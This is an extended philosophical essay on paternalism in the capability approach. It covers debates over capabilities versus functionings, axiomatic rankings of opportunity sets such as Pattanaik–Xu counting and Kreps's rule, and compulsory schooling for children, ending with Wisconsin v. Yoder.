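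Such a rule still needs a justification, and respect is only one candidate. According to Begon, Olsaretti argues that people benefit from a valuable functioning only if they endorse it, and that free choice is the best way to secure endorsement. Begon objects that the case for free choice then depends on the facts, since sufficiently effective brainwashing might secure endorsement better. Olsaretti answers that nobody knows enough to identify the cases where force would work. Begon calls that scant protection, which is right if the question is whether paternalism could ever be justified. But it gives people more protection against actual officials, who don't know enough either.

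### Options that nobody wants

Richard Arneson objected that capability sets include opportunities that do nobody any good. A person's capability set contains an enormous number of things she will never want to do, and it is hard to see how these make her better off. Arneson did not object to opportunities as such, since he argued that egalitarians should aim at equal opportunity for welfare (Arneson 1989).

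Arneson's later position gives even less weight to unused options. In *Two cheers for capabilities* (2012), he uses an account of well-being that Begon describes as independent of people's preferences. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, giving someone control that she will use to reject those things seems a poor way to help her. In a 1999 passage that Pettit quotes, Arneson supposed that a defender of capability must be relying on a right to run one's own life, even when one is certain to run it badly.

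He also holds that a life can go well without some of the items on Nussbaum's list. A mathematician might be absorbed in her work and her few friends, take no interest in animals or plants, and never play anything, yet little seems to be wrong with her life. The standard answer is that Nussbaum requires only the capability for these things. The philosopher Brune quotes Nussbaum's explanation that "capability means opportunity to select". Nussbaum therefore does not object to the mathematician's life as long as the mathematician could spend time in the countryside or join a chess club.

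That answer defeats the charge that the list dictates a way of life, but it doesn't answer everything Arneson says. Suppose the mathematician lives in a city with no access to the natural world and doesn't mind. By Nussbaum's test she is below a threshold, so her society is treating her unjustly, although her life is going well and a park would not improve it. Nussbaum could reply that the mathematician may change her mind, that her neighbours may want the park, and that officials should not sort citizens by what they are likely to enjoy. These are good reasons to build a park, but they don't show that an option she will never use makes her own life better.

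Some options matter even when unused. The Amish woman who never votes would still lose standing as a citizen if the law took her vote away. Arneson's point is therefore strongest for options that confer no status and that nobody is likely to want, and it matters most when money is short. If a district can pay either for a sports hall that nobody will use or for a teacher who would get five more girls through secondary school, he would choose the teacher. Sen can agree, because he weighs capabilities by what people have reason to value. Nussbaum can let the teacher come first for a time, but if the hall would be the only place to play, she has to count its absence as an injustice.

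Begon (2017) finds a related fault in Nussbaum's list. An opportunity to achieve a functioning is of little use to people who do not value it or cannot achieve it. She would instead define capabilities as control over areas of life. A man with an incurable disease cannot have the opportunity to be healthy, but he can have control over his treatment. This definition is more inclusive, but it won't satisfy Arneson, because control over one's health, as Begon understands it, includes even the opportunity to contract malaria, an option that clearly benefits nobody.

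### Choice as part of the achievement

Sen's refined functionings, such as "not eating when food is available", include the choice in the achievement, so they might seem to satisfy both sides. Robeyns describes the proposal as a conceptual move that attempts to bridge the choice between functionings and capabilities.

Whether this settles anything depends on cases where the two aims pull apart. Take three young women. Asha attends college and could have learned a trade. Bina attends college and had no alternative. Chitra is learning a trade and could have gone to college. In Sen's notation they have:

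- Asha: college/{college, trade}
- Bina: college/{college}
- Chitra: trade/{college, trade}

A planner who wants people in college and ignores their options ranks Asha and Bina equally, with Chitra below them. One who looks only at options ranks Asha and Chitra equally, with Bina below them. If both planners use refined functionings, they can describe all three women in the same terms, and neither ranks Asha below anyone, but they still disagree about how to rank Bina and Chitra.

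The two sides disagree about how much having had an alternative is worth, and a scoring rule can include that value but cannot determine it. Suppose college is worth 3, the trade is worth 2, and having had an alternative is worth k. Asha then scores 3 + k, Bina scores 3 and Chitra scores 2 + k, so Chitra is better off than Bina only if k is greater than 1. Someone who cares only about achievements sets k at zero, while someone who cares a great deal about options sets it high.

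So the term "refined functionings" mostly renames the dispute, but it is useful. People who think development should aim at achievements can use it to distinguish Gandhi from a famine victim without changing their view, and it makes the choice between achievements and capabilities a question of degree instead of all-or-nothing.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey, whom Begon lists among those who favour functionings, is associated with a version that goes further. As Robeyns presents it, a planner can count the exercise of choice as a functioning. A woman who drifted into college without considering any of her options would then get little credit for choosing, despite having many options. Cohen's worry applies here too, because choosing is an activity. If it always counted as an achievement, a patient who deliberated over her medicine would be doing better than one who got the same medicine from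 a doctor she trusted. Perhaps for this reason, Robeyns says that a planner would include choice only "where appropriate".

### Responsibility and membership

Many philosophers would aim only at giving people opportunities, because they think people are responsible for how they use them. If two people have equal capabilities and one wastes hers, they would say the resulting inequality is not unjust. Robeyns gives two reasons to doubt this. Adults make systematic mistakes, often from habit or impulse, and harm their own interests without intending to. And in practice it is often impossible to find out why someone made a choice that left her worse off, let alone whether she was responsible for the cause.

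The man who stayed away from the clinic may not care about his health. He may also be depressed, or a nurse may have humiliated him on his last visit. If the district cannot tell which, it is safer to record that he is still ill than that he had the chance to be treated. This is a reason to count functionings, and perhaps to send someone to talk to him, but not yet to force treatment on him. Robeyns thinks a capability theory can consistently protect people from their own irrationality or leave them free to err, depending on its other commitments.

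Her argument about institutions does support requirements. In her view, a state that offers generous welfare rights, with broad public support, may require its members to acquire certain functionings in return, such as reading and writing, or speaking a language they need to find work. Her reasons are reciprocity, feasibility and stability. These concern the other members and the survival of the scheme, so a requirement based on them is not paternalist.

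To treat people fairly, the state would have to distinguish those who could learn the language but haven't from those who can't. Robeyns admits that this can be very hard. The same difficulty undermined judgements of responsibility, and it is more serious here because a mistake could make someone lose her benefits.

Some capabilities also exist only because other people have achieved the matching functioning. A child has a secure opportunity to avoid measles only if enough other families have vaccinated their children. If every family could vaccinate but few did, that protection would disappear. Even a government that cared only about capabilities would therefore have to care how many families vaccinate. It would also have to care whether people achieve some education and mental health, because they need some of each to choose at all.

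Robeyns concludes that there are sound reasons for using capabilities alone, functionings alone, or a mixture, and that the choice depends largely on what a theory is for. It also depends on practical constraints, the theorist's other moral principles and how rational she thinks people are. This is enough guidance for some purposes. A doctor surveying undernourishment should record everyone who is undernourished, including those who are fasting, because their bodies are in the same danger, whereas a law about food should make sure that people can eat without interfering with those who are fasting.

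The purposes are harder to separate inside one organisation. If a ministry turns the doctor's survey into a target for its staff, they have a reason to press food on someone who is fasting. The village's district officer had the same reason to bring in a girl who had declined school.

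## Freedom valued without a list, and how sets of options are ranked

Nussbaum protects particular options because of what they let people do. The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks choosing options this way keeps some of the paternalism that capability theorists wanted to avoid. He would also value freedom itself, whatever people are free to do. This requires a way to tell which of two people has more freedom, which economists have found surprisingly hard to devise.

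### Carter's four accounts

Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that capability theorists seem to move back and forth between different accounts of how functionings and capabilities are related. They emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, since having an option doesn't force anyone to take it. They return to functionings to avoid fetishism, which here means valuing options for their own sake without asking what they are good for.

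Nussbaum makes capability the political goal, but she also values functionings. Begon's *Capabilities for All?* (2017) quotes her as saying that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if nobody ever used them. Nussbaum adds that health has a value independent of choice, and that a government may to some extent bypass choice to protect it.

Carter examines three accounts that capability theorists might hold, and finds a different degree of paternalism in each. The degrees could differ because theorists can value options for different reasons. A theorist who values options only because people use them to function well would have little reason to respect a refusal that left someone worse off. If she instead counts choosing as one part of functioning well, she has a reason to leave people a choice, but health could outweigh it.

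Carter's third account is less paternalist than the first two. What matters is that people have certain specific capabilities, and the state does not make anyone use them. But someone still has to choose the capabilities, and in the passage Begon quotes, Carter says this requires a list of functionings specified in advance. His fourth account adds a concern for freedom whatever its content. He claims that only this account would remove all paternalism, and that the capability approach itself gives its supporters no reason to reject this account.

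Carter explains this way of valuing freedom in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview by Costella (2021). The freedom to train as a nurse has value because nursing has value. If freedom is also valuable as such, then the value of a person's options depends partly on how much freedom they give her in total, which Carter calls her overall freedom. He argues that a measure of overall freedom must ignore how valuable her particular options are, because otherwise it would only count the value of options such as nursing a second time.

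Carter accepts that the content of a freedom matters, so he can respond to Nussbaum's example of husbands who could legally rape their wives. On the fourth account, a husband's impunity adds to his freedom. But the law takes freedom from his wife, and the content of his freedom is a separate reason to oppose the law. Carter thinks people have a right to equal freedom, which such a law violates. Nussbaum, who thinks some freedoms are unjust by definition, would object to counting the impunity in the husband's favour at all.

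The fourth account would also change what a government gives people. According to Begon, Carter thinks a state would be more neutral if, as far as possible, it gave people cash and let them pursue whichever capability they wished. Suppose a man cannot walk and cares most about building a temple. The state could pay for an operation that would let him walk, or it could give him the same amount in cash, which he could spend on either the operation or the temple.

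Offering him only the operation is perfectionist, because the state treats walking as a better use of the money than building temples. By the usual definition it isn't paternalist, because he can refuse the offer and so it doesn't interfere with his liberty. Carter's claim about removing every trace of paternalism is therefore plausible only in a wider sense of the word, in which deciding which options are good for someone is already paternalist.

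But cash has limits too. A man who uses a wheelchair cannot use his payment to make the town's buses accessible, because other people run them. Officials also have to decide how large the payment should be, and that probably requires comparing what he can do with what other people can do.

Carter has a further reason for wanting the state to focus on money and legal freedoms. He thinks a state treats its citizens as equals only if it declines to grade the capacities that make them moral agents, once those capacities have passed a minimum. He calls this "opacity respect". A ministry that tested every adult's practical reasoning to bring the weakest up to the average would violate it. Carter told Costella that many capability theorists may escape this objection, because they now want everyone to have enough of each capability and do not insist on equality.

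### Control instead of approved functionings

Begon shares Carter's worry about lists of valuable functionings, but her proposal, that capabilities are control over areas of life, still needs a list. She asks which areas, or domains, people must control to lead a dignified life, rather than which functionings are essential to one, as Nussbaum does.

Begon's main test case is asexuality. Nussbaum includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity. A celibate monk has such opportunities and declines them, which Nussbaum can easily accept. An asexual woman feels no sexual desire. She may choose to have sex, perhaps for a partner's sake, but Begon argues that she won't get sexual satisfaction from it, so she cannot have the capability. If a dignified life requires that capability, she is not leading one, although she may think her life is going perfectly well.

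Nussbaum could remove sexual satisfaction from her list, but then people for whom sex is important would lose a protection they need. She could instead ask for a treatment, if one existed, to be available to asexual people who wanted it. Begon does not object to offering a treatment, but she objects to justifying it by claiming that a life without sexual satisfaction lacks something every dignified life needs, because that claim insults asexual people even if they can refuse the treatment.

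She compares two reasons an official could give an atheist for protecting religious worship. The first is that the opportunity to worship is essential to any dignified life. The second is that worship is part of the life some reasonable people want. An atheist can accept the second reason without agreeing that his own life is missing something.

Nussbaum could also treat sexual satisfaction as she treats health, where a just society owes people the right conditions and the rest is luck. Society might then owe the asexual woman only the absence of laws, violence and stigma that would stop her having a satisfying sex life. Her society would not be unjust on this view, but her orientation would count as bad luck, which she denies.

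Begon's version avoids this. The woman needs the power to decide whether to have a sexual relationship, a romantic relationship without sex, or neither, and she can have that power in full. She may also need other people to know that asexuality exists, so Begon suggests education programmes.

For a deaf woman who uses sign language and does not want to hear, the change makes a larger practical difference. If hearing is the approved functioning, society owes her a cochlear implant, and once she refuses it, she has no further claim based on hearing. If she is entitled instead to control over her sensory experience and the other parts of life that deafness affects, she can claim schooling in sign language, interpreters and visible traffic signals. Deaf people who want an implant can still have one.

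Nussbaum would pay for some of this anyway, since she thinks well-designed public spaces would let nearly everyone achieve the central functionings. But in a passage Begon quotes, she writes that where changing institutions is not enough, a society could cure a condition because it is good for a human being to be able to function in these ways. The deaf woman rejects that reason. Giving her cash, as Carter would, avoids insulting her, but she could not use it to buy the town visible traffic signals. Begon's proposal handles her case better than Nussbaum's or Carter's.

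Begon's account still depends on functionings to some extent. She admits that we can identify the important domains only by looking at what people value doing within them. Control over sexual life, for example, matters because the things people do with that control matter. She defends the account by arguing that a domain contains many functionings, none of them compulsory for a good life, and that people with unusual bodies and preferences should help to define the domain.

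Begon's view therefore differs from Nussbaum's partly in how wide the domains are. Control over whether one can hear is close to the capability to hear, while control over one's life in general is close to Carter's freedom as such. Begon needs domains between these two, and her examples are more persuasive than any rule she gives for drawing the boundaries.

Begon does want boundaries. In her view, being entitled to healthcare options does not entitle someone to the same amount in cash to spend on a Stradivarius. She also considers Claassen and Marcus Düwell's "Humourless Warrior", an imagined character who has no sense of humour and is inclined to violence. She would let him fight willing opponents, and thinks tax breaks for martial arts clubs might be reasonable as support for recreation. But she doubts that people would ever agree that control over aggression, for its own sake, is essential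 to a dignified life.

So Begon is less neutral than Carter about what people may claim, but more neutral than Nussbaum about what they do with it. Both Begon and Carter still have to compare amounts of freedom or control. If a district opens a second college and closes a workshop, for example, it isn't obvious whether the local girls have gained or lost control over their working lives.

### Why three axioms lead to counting

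Economists have approached this by asking how to rank sets of options. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, begins with a finite set X of everything a person might be able to choose. Any non-empty group of options from X is an opportunity set. A ≿ B means that set A gives at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means that it gives more, and A ∼ B means that the two give the same. The method is to state axioms, which are conditions a sensible ranking should meet, and then work out which rankings meet them.

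Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved a well-known result using three axioms:

1. All sets with a single option give the same freedom: {x} ∼ {y}.
2. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}.

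The first axiom is that nobody has freedom of choice if there is nothing to choose between. The second is that having an alternative adds to freedom, and the third is that a new option adds equally to any set that lacks it. Although each looks reasonable, if the ranking is also transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), the only ranking that satisfies all three is by the number of options in each set. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle "naive".

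To see how this conclusion follows from the axioms, suppose the options are nursing college, a tailoring apprenticeship, work in a brick kiln and domestic service far from home.

- By the first axiom, {nursing} ∼ {kiln}. Add tailoring to both, and by the third axiom {nursing, tailoring} ∼ {kiln, tailoring}.
- By the first axiom again, {tailoring} ∼ {service}. Add the kiln to both, and {kiln, tailoring} ∼ {kiln, service}.
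- By transitivity, {nursing, tailoring} ∼ {kiln, service}.

Swapping one option at a time in this way can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size rank equally. The second axiom ranks {nursing, tailoring} above {nursing}, and the third lets us add the same options to both sets, so a set with one more option always ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends only on how many options each set contains.

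Sen objected to this result. He thought a person choosing among three options she considers dismal has less freedom than a person choosing among three she considers good, although they are equally free if we only count options. If Sen is right, at least one of the axioms must be wrong.

The first axiom is an obvious one to doubt, since it implies that a girl whose only option is the kiln is as free as a girl whose only option is nursing college. Neither girl has a choice, but each is free to do one thing, and these things differ greatly in value. Carter complained that the axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice, and this example shows why it helps to distinguish them.

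The third axiom also ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one girl can get to college only on foot and another only on a blue bus. Under the first axiom, they tie. Then a green bus that both girls can use starts running on the same route. Under the third axiom, they still tie, although the first girl now has two very different ways to travel and the second has two that are almost the same. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed a criterion that compares the range of the options in each set, and a way to combine it with counting when the two conflict.

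The number of options also depends on how one describes them. If the nursing college runs a morning course and an evening course, these could be counted as one option for a girl or two, and an official whose budget depended on the count would have an incentive to report two.

Carter would add up the combinations of actions that a person could perform together, allowing for how likely it is that nobody prevents them, rather than simply count options. This would distinguish a girl who can both attend school and fetch water from a girl who can do only one or the other. He criticises the economists for treating freedom as a set of options without asking what makes those options available or unavailable. A girl may lack an option because her father forbids it or because the river has flooded, and the difference matters for many political purposes.

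But his measure, like counting, ignores how good the options are, so Sen's objection applies to it too. Carter can answer the objection with his distinction between two kinds of value. The person with three dismal options may have as much freedom as the other and still be much worse off, because her freedom is worth less to her in terms of everything else she cares about. On this view, Sen has mistaken a difference in the value of their freedom for a difference in its amount.

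That answer is consistent, but it makes the amount of freedom less important. If a district had to choose between giving girls three dismal jobs and giving them three good ones, the amount of freedom wouldn't help it decide, and it would have to rely entirely on the value of the options. Matthew Kramer, another philosopher who measures freedom, combines both considerations in one number. He starts with the physical extent of the actions open to a person and adjusts it for the value of those actions. Carter rejects this because he thinks it again confuses the two kinds of value.

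The economist Robert Sugden goes further and denies that anyone can measure the amount of freedom. He agrees with Carter that opportunity is valuable in itself, but thinks that any way of measuring it reflects some view about what matters. Carter replies that a measure only has to avoid evaluative terms in its definition. Someone could have ethical reasons for measuring the physical extent of people's possible actions, and the measure itself would still not indicate which actions were good. His reply shows that such a measure could exist, but not that its results would match what people ordinarily mean by having more freedom.

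### Four rules on the same sets

Other rules take account of what the options are like. To compare them with counting, imagine Divya, who is sixteen and will choose her work at eighteen. She does not know what she will want by then, but she is equally likely to want a profession or to want to stay near home. The scores below show how good each option would be for her in each case.

| Option | If she wants a profession | If she wants to stay near home | Average |
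|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing college | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Tailoring apprenticeship | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Family shop | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Brick kiln | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Domestic service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Picking waste | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One alternative to counting is to value a set by its best element. A planner takes the option in each set with the highest average score for Divya and ignores the rest. He would rank the sets this way if he cared only about how well she ended up and she had to choose today.

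The economist David Kreps proposed another rule in 1979, to explain why people like to keep their options open. He assumed that a larger set is never worse than a smaller set it contains. He also assumed that if some extra options add nothing to a set, they add nothing to any larger set containing it. He then proved that anyone who ranks sets in this way behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes and expected to pick the best option once she knew them. If p(s) is the probability that her tastes will be s, and u(x, s) is how good option x would then be, the value of set A is

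V(A) = Σₛ p(s) · max { u(x, s) : x in A }

For Divya, this means finding the best score in each column and averaging the two. With {nursing, tailoring}, she would choose nursing in the first case, which scores 10, and tailoring in the second, which scores 8, so the set is worth 9.

The last rule counts only options that a reasonable person might want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden used a similar idea in 1982, which they called "eligibility". Suppose reasonable people might want nursing, tailoring or the shop, but no reasonable person would want the other three jobs.

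| Set | Number of options | Best element | Kreps's value | Options a reasonable person might want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nursing | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| B: nursing, tailoring | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| C: nursing, kiln | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| D: kiln, service, waste | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E: tailoring, shop | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Each rule ranks the five sets in a different order. Counting puts D, the three dismal jobs, at the top, while every other rule puts it last. Sen's objection is hard to reject here.

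The best-element rule ranks A, B and C equally. A planner who used it could close the tailoring workshop without recording any loss to a girl who also had a place at nursing college. Sen's thought experiment about losing the lives one has not chosen was meant to show that this is a mistake. The mistake is clearer in Divya's case, because she may well want to be a tailor by the time she has to decide.

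Kreps's rule reflects the loss, since B is worth 9 and A only 7. It also adds nothing for the kiln, which Divya would never choose if she could go to nursing college, so it is the most sensible of the four rules for a girl who is still making up her mind. But it values options only as insurance against a change of mind. If Divya became certain that she wanted to be a nurse, tailoring would add nothing to the value of her set. By this rule, the Amish woman who will certainly never vote would lose nothing if the law took her vote away. The rule leaves out standing as a citizen and anything Carter would call the value of freedom as such.

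The best-element rule and counting are both special cases of Kreps's formula. If there is only one possible state of Divya's future tastes, the formula ranks sets by their best elements. Suppose instead that there are as many possible states as there are options in X, that the states are equally likely, and that in each state she would want a different option and care nothing for the others. A set then gives her what she wants in as many states as it has options, so the formula ranks sets by their size.

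Counting therefore makes sense for someone who has no idea what a person will want. That explains both its appeal and its results for D. A state that refuses on principle to guess at its citizens' preferences is drawn towards counting, but most people know enough about girls like Divya to say that picking waste is less likely than nursing to be the one thing she wants. (Carter would resist this interpretation, since he thinks freedom has a value beyond its usefulness to people with uncertain tastes.)

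The reasonable-person rule ignores Divya's scores. It ranks E equal to B, although she would much rather have B. It also ranks E above A, although she would prefer nursing college alone to a choice between tailoring and the shop. Ignoring her preferences can be an advantage. If Divya had grown up expecting to work at the kiln and had stopped wanting anything else, the best-element rule and Kreps's rule would both rank sets of options by those resigned preferences. The reasonable-person rule would still count nursing as a valuable option, because other people might want to be nurses.

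The drawback is that someone has to decide what is reasonable. Officials who can all hear may think that no reasonable person would choose to remain deaf, and they would then give no weight to the life the deaf woman prefers. Consulting deaf people, as Begon would, makes that mistake less likely. But excluding options as unreasonable still requires a judgement about which lives are worth wanting, and this is close to the question Sen and Nussbaum disagreed about in their debate over a list.

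One might try to avoid that judgement by counting only the options a reasonable person would choose from the set in front of her. D would then no longer score zero, because somebody who had to choose from it would choose something. If reasonable people disagreed about whether the kiln or domestic service was worse, D would score at least 2 and beat a set containing only nursing college. The revised rule can also penalise an improvement. If the state added to E a scholarship so generous that every reasonable person would take it, E's score would fall from 2 to 1, although Divya would have lost nothing.

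The best rule depends partly on who is using it. Divya's teacher, advising one girl about what to keep open, can ask her what she might want and apply Kreps's rule. A ministry that promises all girls equal freedom has to compare them with one another, and Carter points out that principles of this kind need a measure of how much freedom each person has, which a ranking of one person's options does not supply. Divya's scores help only if a 7 means the same for her as for her neighbour. The ministry can count reasonable options for both girls without knowing whether their scores are comparable, but it will have to defend to each of them its view of what is reasonable.

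## Children and compulsory schooling

Nussbaum makes capability the goal for adults but would require certain functionings of children. She defends compulsory education and health care for them, and an age of consent that protects their bodies regardless of their wishes. Schweiger and Graf (2015), in *Social Justice for Children*, quote a 2006 passage in which she justifies requiring functionings of children by citing "the child's cognitive immaturity" and "the importance of such functioning in enabling adult capabilities".

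The argument from immaturity is that a six-year-old cannot judge what reading will be worth to her at thirty. The argument from preparation is that she is unlikely to read well at thirty if nobody teaches her as a child. The two are easy to mistake for one argument because both apply to the same child.

Dixon and Nussbaum (2012), in *Children's Rights and a Capabilities Approach*, illustrate the argument from preparation with an observation by Adam Smith. Scottish children in his day went to publicly provided schools, while English children went straight to work in factories, which Smith thought left their human capacities "mutilated and deformed". Dixon and Nussbaum say the core moral intuition behind the capability approach is that people are born with undeveloped abilities, and that it is a tragic waste if nobody helps them to develop.

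### Where the two arguments separate

An adult with a severe cognitive disability may be no better able than a small child to judge a medical treatment, and may never become able to. The argument from immaturity applies to her as much as to the child, but the argument from preparation may not, because there may be no later capability to prepare her for.

Dixon and Nussbaum hold that she is entitled to every capability on the list, up to the same threshold as everyone else. They don't conclude that the state should simply require functionings of her. If help and explanation at the polling station would enable her to vote, she should get them. If she still cannot vote, a surrogate should try to find out what she wants and vote accordingly or, if that is impossible, vote in her interest.

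A person's inability to choose shows that someone else has to choose for her, but not what they should choose. A six-year-old's immaturity explains why her refusal does not settle whether she goes to school, but her parents could accept that and still send her to work. To show that they should choose school, Nussbaum needs the argument from preparation, or some other account of what is good for children.

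The argument from preparation has the opposite problem, because it applies to adults too. Lessons would teach an illiterate woman of thirty to read, as they would a child, and most skills need practice at any age. If that were enough to justify compulsion, a government could force adults to take classes in swimming or public speaking. Nussbaum avoids this by requiring only children to attend school, and she needs the argument from immaturity to explain why. Her list sets a further limit, since what the child practises has to matter for a central capability.

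Even together, the two arguments leave out what children gain from school while they are still children. A nine-year-old with an illness that will kill her before she grows up still seems to have something to gain from school, even though it cannot prepare her for adult life. In *The New Law of the Child*, Dailey and Rosenbury complain that existing law reduces children's interests to dependency and the attainment of autonomy. They would also count interests that children have now, such as encountering new ideas and having relationships with people besides their parents. A good school serves those interests even if the child never uses what she learns there as an adult.

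### Practice in choosing

People also learn to choose by choosing, so the argument from preparation sometimes counts against compulsion. A girl whose parents and teachers decide everything until she is eighteen will have had no practice deciding for herself. Dixon and Nussbaum take this point from the legal scholar Emily Buss, who argues that adolescents sometimes need rights because they need practice using them, not because they are ready.

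Dixon and Nussbaum would give children as much freedom to decide as their actual or potential capacity for reasoned choice allows. Young children could make some decisions within safe limits, while adolescents might have rights over religion, reproduction and which parent they live with. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) similarly requires states to let children who can form views express them, and to give those views weight according to their age and maturity.

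Saito (2003), in *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach to Education*, examines two roles that education might play, which are enlarging a person's capacities and opportunities and developing her judgement about how to use them. Compulsory schooling could serve the first role and neglect the second. A school can require a twelve-year-old to attend and still let her choose a subject, argue with the teacher, or help decide how the class spends its money. Requiring her to attend is justified by preparing her to make her own choices, so a school that never lets her choose anything fails by that standard.

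Such judgements can be uncertain, as in the case of voting. Dixon and Nussbaum think that making young people wait for the vote might teach them to take it seriously, or might put them off politics at a formative age. They leave the decision to each country. They also think that excluding any adult would almost certainly be an insult, but that excluding children need not be if the average child really is less capable of political judgement than the average adult.

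### Owing children the achievement itself

Schweiger and Graf go further than Nussbaum, arguing that a just society owes young children achieved functionings, such as being healthy and being educated, and should phase in capabilities as the children mature. In their view, capabilities matter most by adulthood, and the state should then stop imposing functionings on people who do not want them.

They accept that childhood functionings build adult capabilities, but their case does not rest on that alone. An adult gains real freedom from having many options, whereas a toddler gains little and may find the decision a burden. Eating well, being safe and being loved are what matter for her. This view explains better than Nussbaum's two arguments why we owe something to the dying nine-year-old. It also gives a simple answer to Cohen's example of the baby, which is that we owe the baby nourishment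 as a matter of justice.

Schweiger and Graf use the idea of "evolving capabilities", which they take from Jérôme Ballet, Mario Biggeri and Flavio Comim, to describe how children grow out of this condition. A child's achieved functionings, together with her resources, her abilities and the rules she lives under, determine what she could do next. Her functionings in the next period come from those possibilities, and the process repeats. A girl who learns to read at seven can follow a science lesson at twelve, which makes a nursing course possible at eighteen. If she does not learn to read, the later options may never appear, however freely she chooses among those she has.

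Some functionings matter more than others. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a functioning "fertile" if achieving it helps a person achieve others, as good health usually does. They call a disadvantage "corrosive" if it causes further disadvantages, as childhood abuse often does. Schweiger and Graf think the case for securing actual functionings, and not just opportunities, is clearest for fertile functionings in children.

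This changes how an evaluator should treat a girl in the village who could attend school but does not. If she is eight, Schweiger and Graf would say that she is not getting what society owes her, and the district cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the school is open. For children her age, the programme with the attendance target has the right target.

Compulsory schooling may still use the wrong methods. Schweiger and Graf base their argument on affluent welfare states, although they believe that many of their claims hold everywhere. A fine for missing school would not help a village girl whose household needs her to fetch water. Dixon and Nussbaum say that any special priority for children should take account of what can reasonably be expected of parents in their society. Villages like hers should therefore have a water pump and a school bus before attendance is enforced.

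Some functionings also cannot be compelled. A district can require a child to attend school and can vaccinate her even if she objects, but it cannot make her have friends or enjoy a game. For play and affection, it can only provide good conditions and protect her from harm. Schweiger and Graf's view works best for health and basic education, where the child benefits even if she is unwilling.

They also argue that someone who was allowed to leave school at seven, or live on junk food, would very likely blame her parents later. If an adult who never went to school resents missing it, that is better evidence of schooling's value than the gratitude of someone who went, because she cannot have learned at school to value it. If she is content, that is weaker evidence against schooling, because she may have adapted to her situation.

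### A fifteen-year-old who refuses

Suppose a girl of fifteen can read well and keep accounts. She has a safe road to school, a running bus and parents who would let her stay, but she wants to leave and learn tailoring from her aunt. She has thought about it and can explain her reasons.

The argument from immaturity is much weaker for adolescents than for a six-year-old. Schweiger and Graf point out that a two-year-old and a twelve-year-old differ more in ability than adults of twenty-five and fifty-five. They also admit that it is unclear whether some adolescents choose any worse than many adults whom the law leaves free to choose. They think treating an adolescent like a toddler humiliates her.

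If only judgement mattered, the district could test this girl's judgement and let her go if she passed. In *Sailing Alone*, Anderson and Claassen (2012) consider such a proposal through the case of Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl who at thirteen planned to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone, and who succeeded in January 2012. They ask whether society may stop a precocious teenager from taking a risk that an adult would be free to take. On balance, they find good reasons not to let individual children qualify for adulthood by meeting criteria that ignore age.

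They argue that childhood is a whole arrangement, which includes limited liability, a duty on parents to supervise, and time to develop autonomy. A girl who became an adult at fifteen by passing a test might lose these protections along with the restrictions. A test would also be awkward for adults, because if a fifteen-year-old could gain her freedom by passing it, people would reasonably ask why a forty-year-old who failed it should keep his.

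Different decisions can have different age limits. According to Clare Ryan's *The Law of Emerging Adults*, during the twentieth century the law came to grant young people liberty and responsibility in stages up to the age of majority. Drerup (2017), in *What Exactly (if Anything) Is Wrong with Paternalism Towards Children?*, reports wide agreement that paternalism in education is legitimate only within limits, including limits of time and subject. A country could therefore let a fifteen-year-old girl choose her religion but still require her to attend school.

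Her refusal also has to count for something. LaFollette, in *Circumscribed Autonomy*, describes a common view in which officials decide what is best for a child and treat her opinion as one more piece of information. That may be right for a child of six. At fifteen, the girl knows things the district does not, such as how bad the teaching is and how much she likes the work, and she will have to live with the result. Officials who want to overrule her should at least have to give her a reason that addresses her own.

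The district's best reason for keeping her in school would come from the argument from preparation. If she could not read, leaving would put her below a threshold that Nussbaum thinks justice guarantees, and the district would be right to refuse. Since she can read, the strength of the argument depends on what two or three more years would add and whether she could return at twenty if she changed her mind. Nussbaum thinks the state may require secondary education as well as primary, because so many later choices depend on it. That is plausible where employers and colleges require a certificate and adults have no way to earn one later.

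If the girl could return to school later, the case for making her stay is weak. The district could require her to continue in some kind of training, count the apprenticeship as training, and keep her school place open. This would preserve most of what compulsion was supposed to protect without forcing her to spend years on lessons she had good reasons to give up.

Compulsory schooling takes some freedom away from a fifteen-year-old girl even if the lessons are useful, as compulsion did from Natasha in Sen's example. But Sen stipulates that Natasha has reflected critically on her plans. A six-year-old who hates getting up in the morning has not done that, while the fifteen-year-old has come much closer.

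### When the parents refuse

Parents may want their children to leave school for the sake of the family's way of life. Dixon and Nussbaum answer that nobody has a legitimate claim to use her capabilities in a way that undermines someone else's central capabilities, including her child's. American courts apply a similar principle to medicine. An adult Jehovah's Witness may sometimes refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, but courts have not let parents refuse one for a child who needs it to live.

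Education mostly follows the same rule. A well-known exception is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Old Order Amish parents to take their children out of school at fourteen, after the eighth grade. Unlike an Amish woman who chooses not to vote, these parents declined an option for their children rather than for themselves.

Still, these children had already had eight years of school, so their situation was closer to the fifteen-year-old's than the six-year-old's. According to Dixon and Nussbaum, the judges' opinions explicitly discussed the children's futures and whether they were likely to find work. The argument from preparation makes this the right question, since a young man who wants to leave the community needs some way to support himself outside it.

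The opinions in Wisconsin v. Yoder did not consider whether Amish girls could support themselves outside the community. After leaving school, Amish boys learn carpentry and farming, which other people will pay them to do, while girls learn only household management. At twenty, a brother and sister may have the same legal right to leave, but only the brother has a trade to live by. Dixon and Nussbaum call this omission a clear problem with the case, and it is a serious one for anyone who defends the exemption by saying that Amish adults can always leave.

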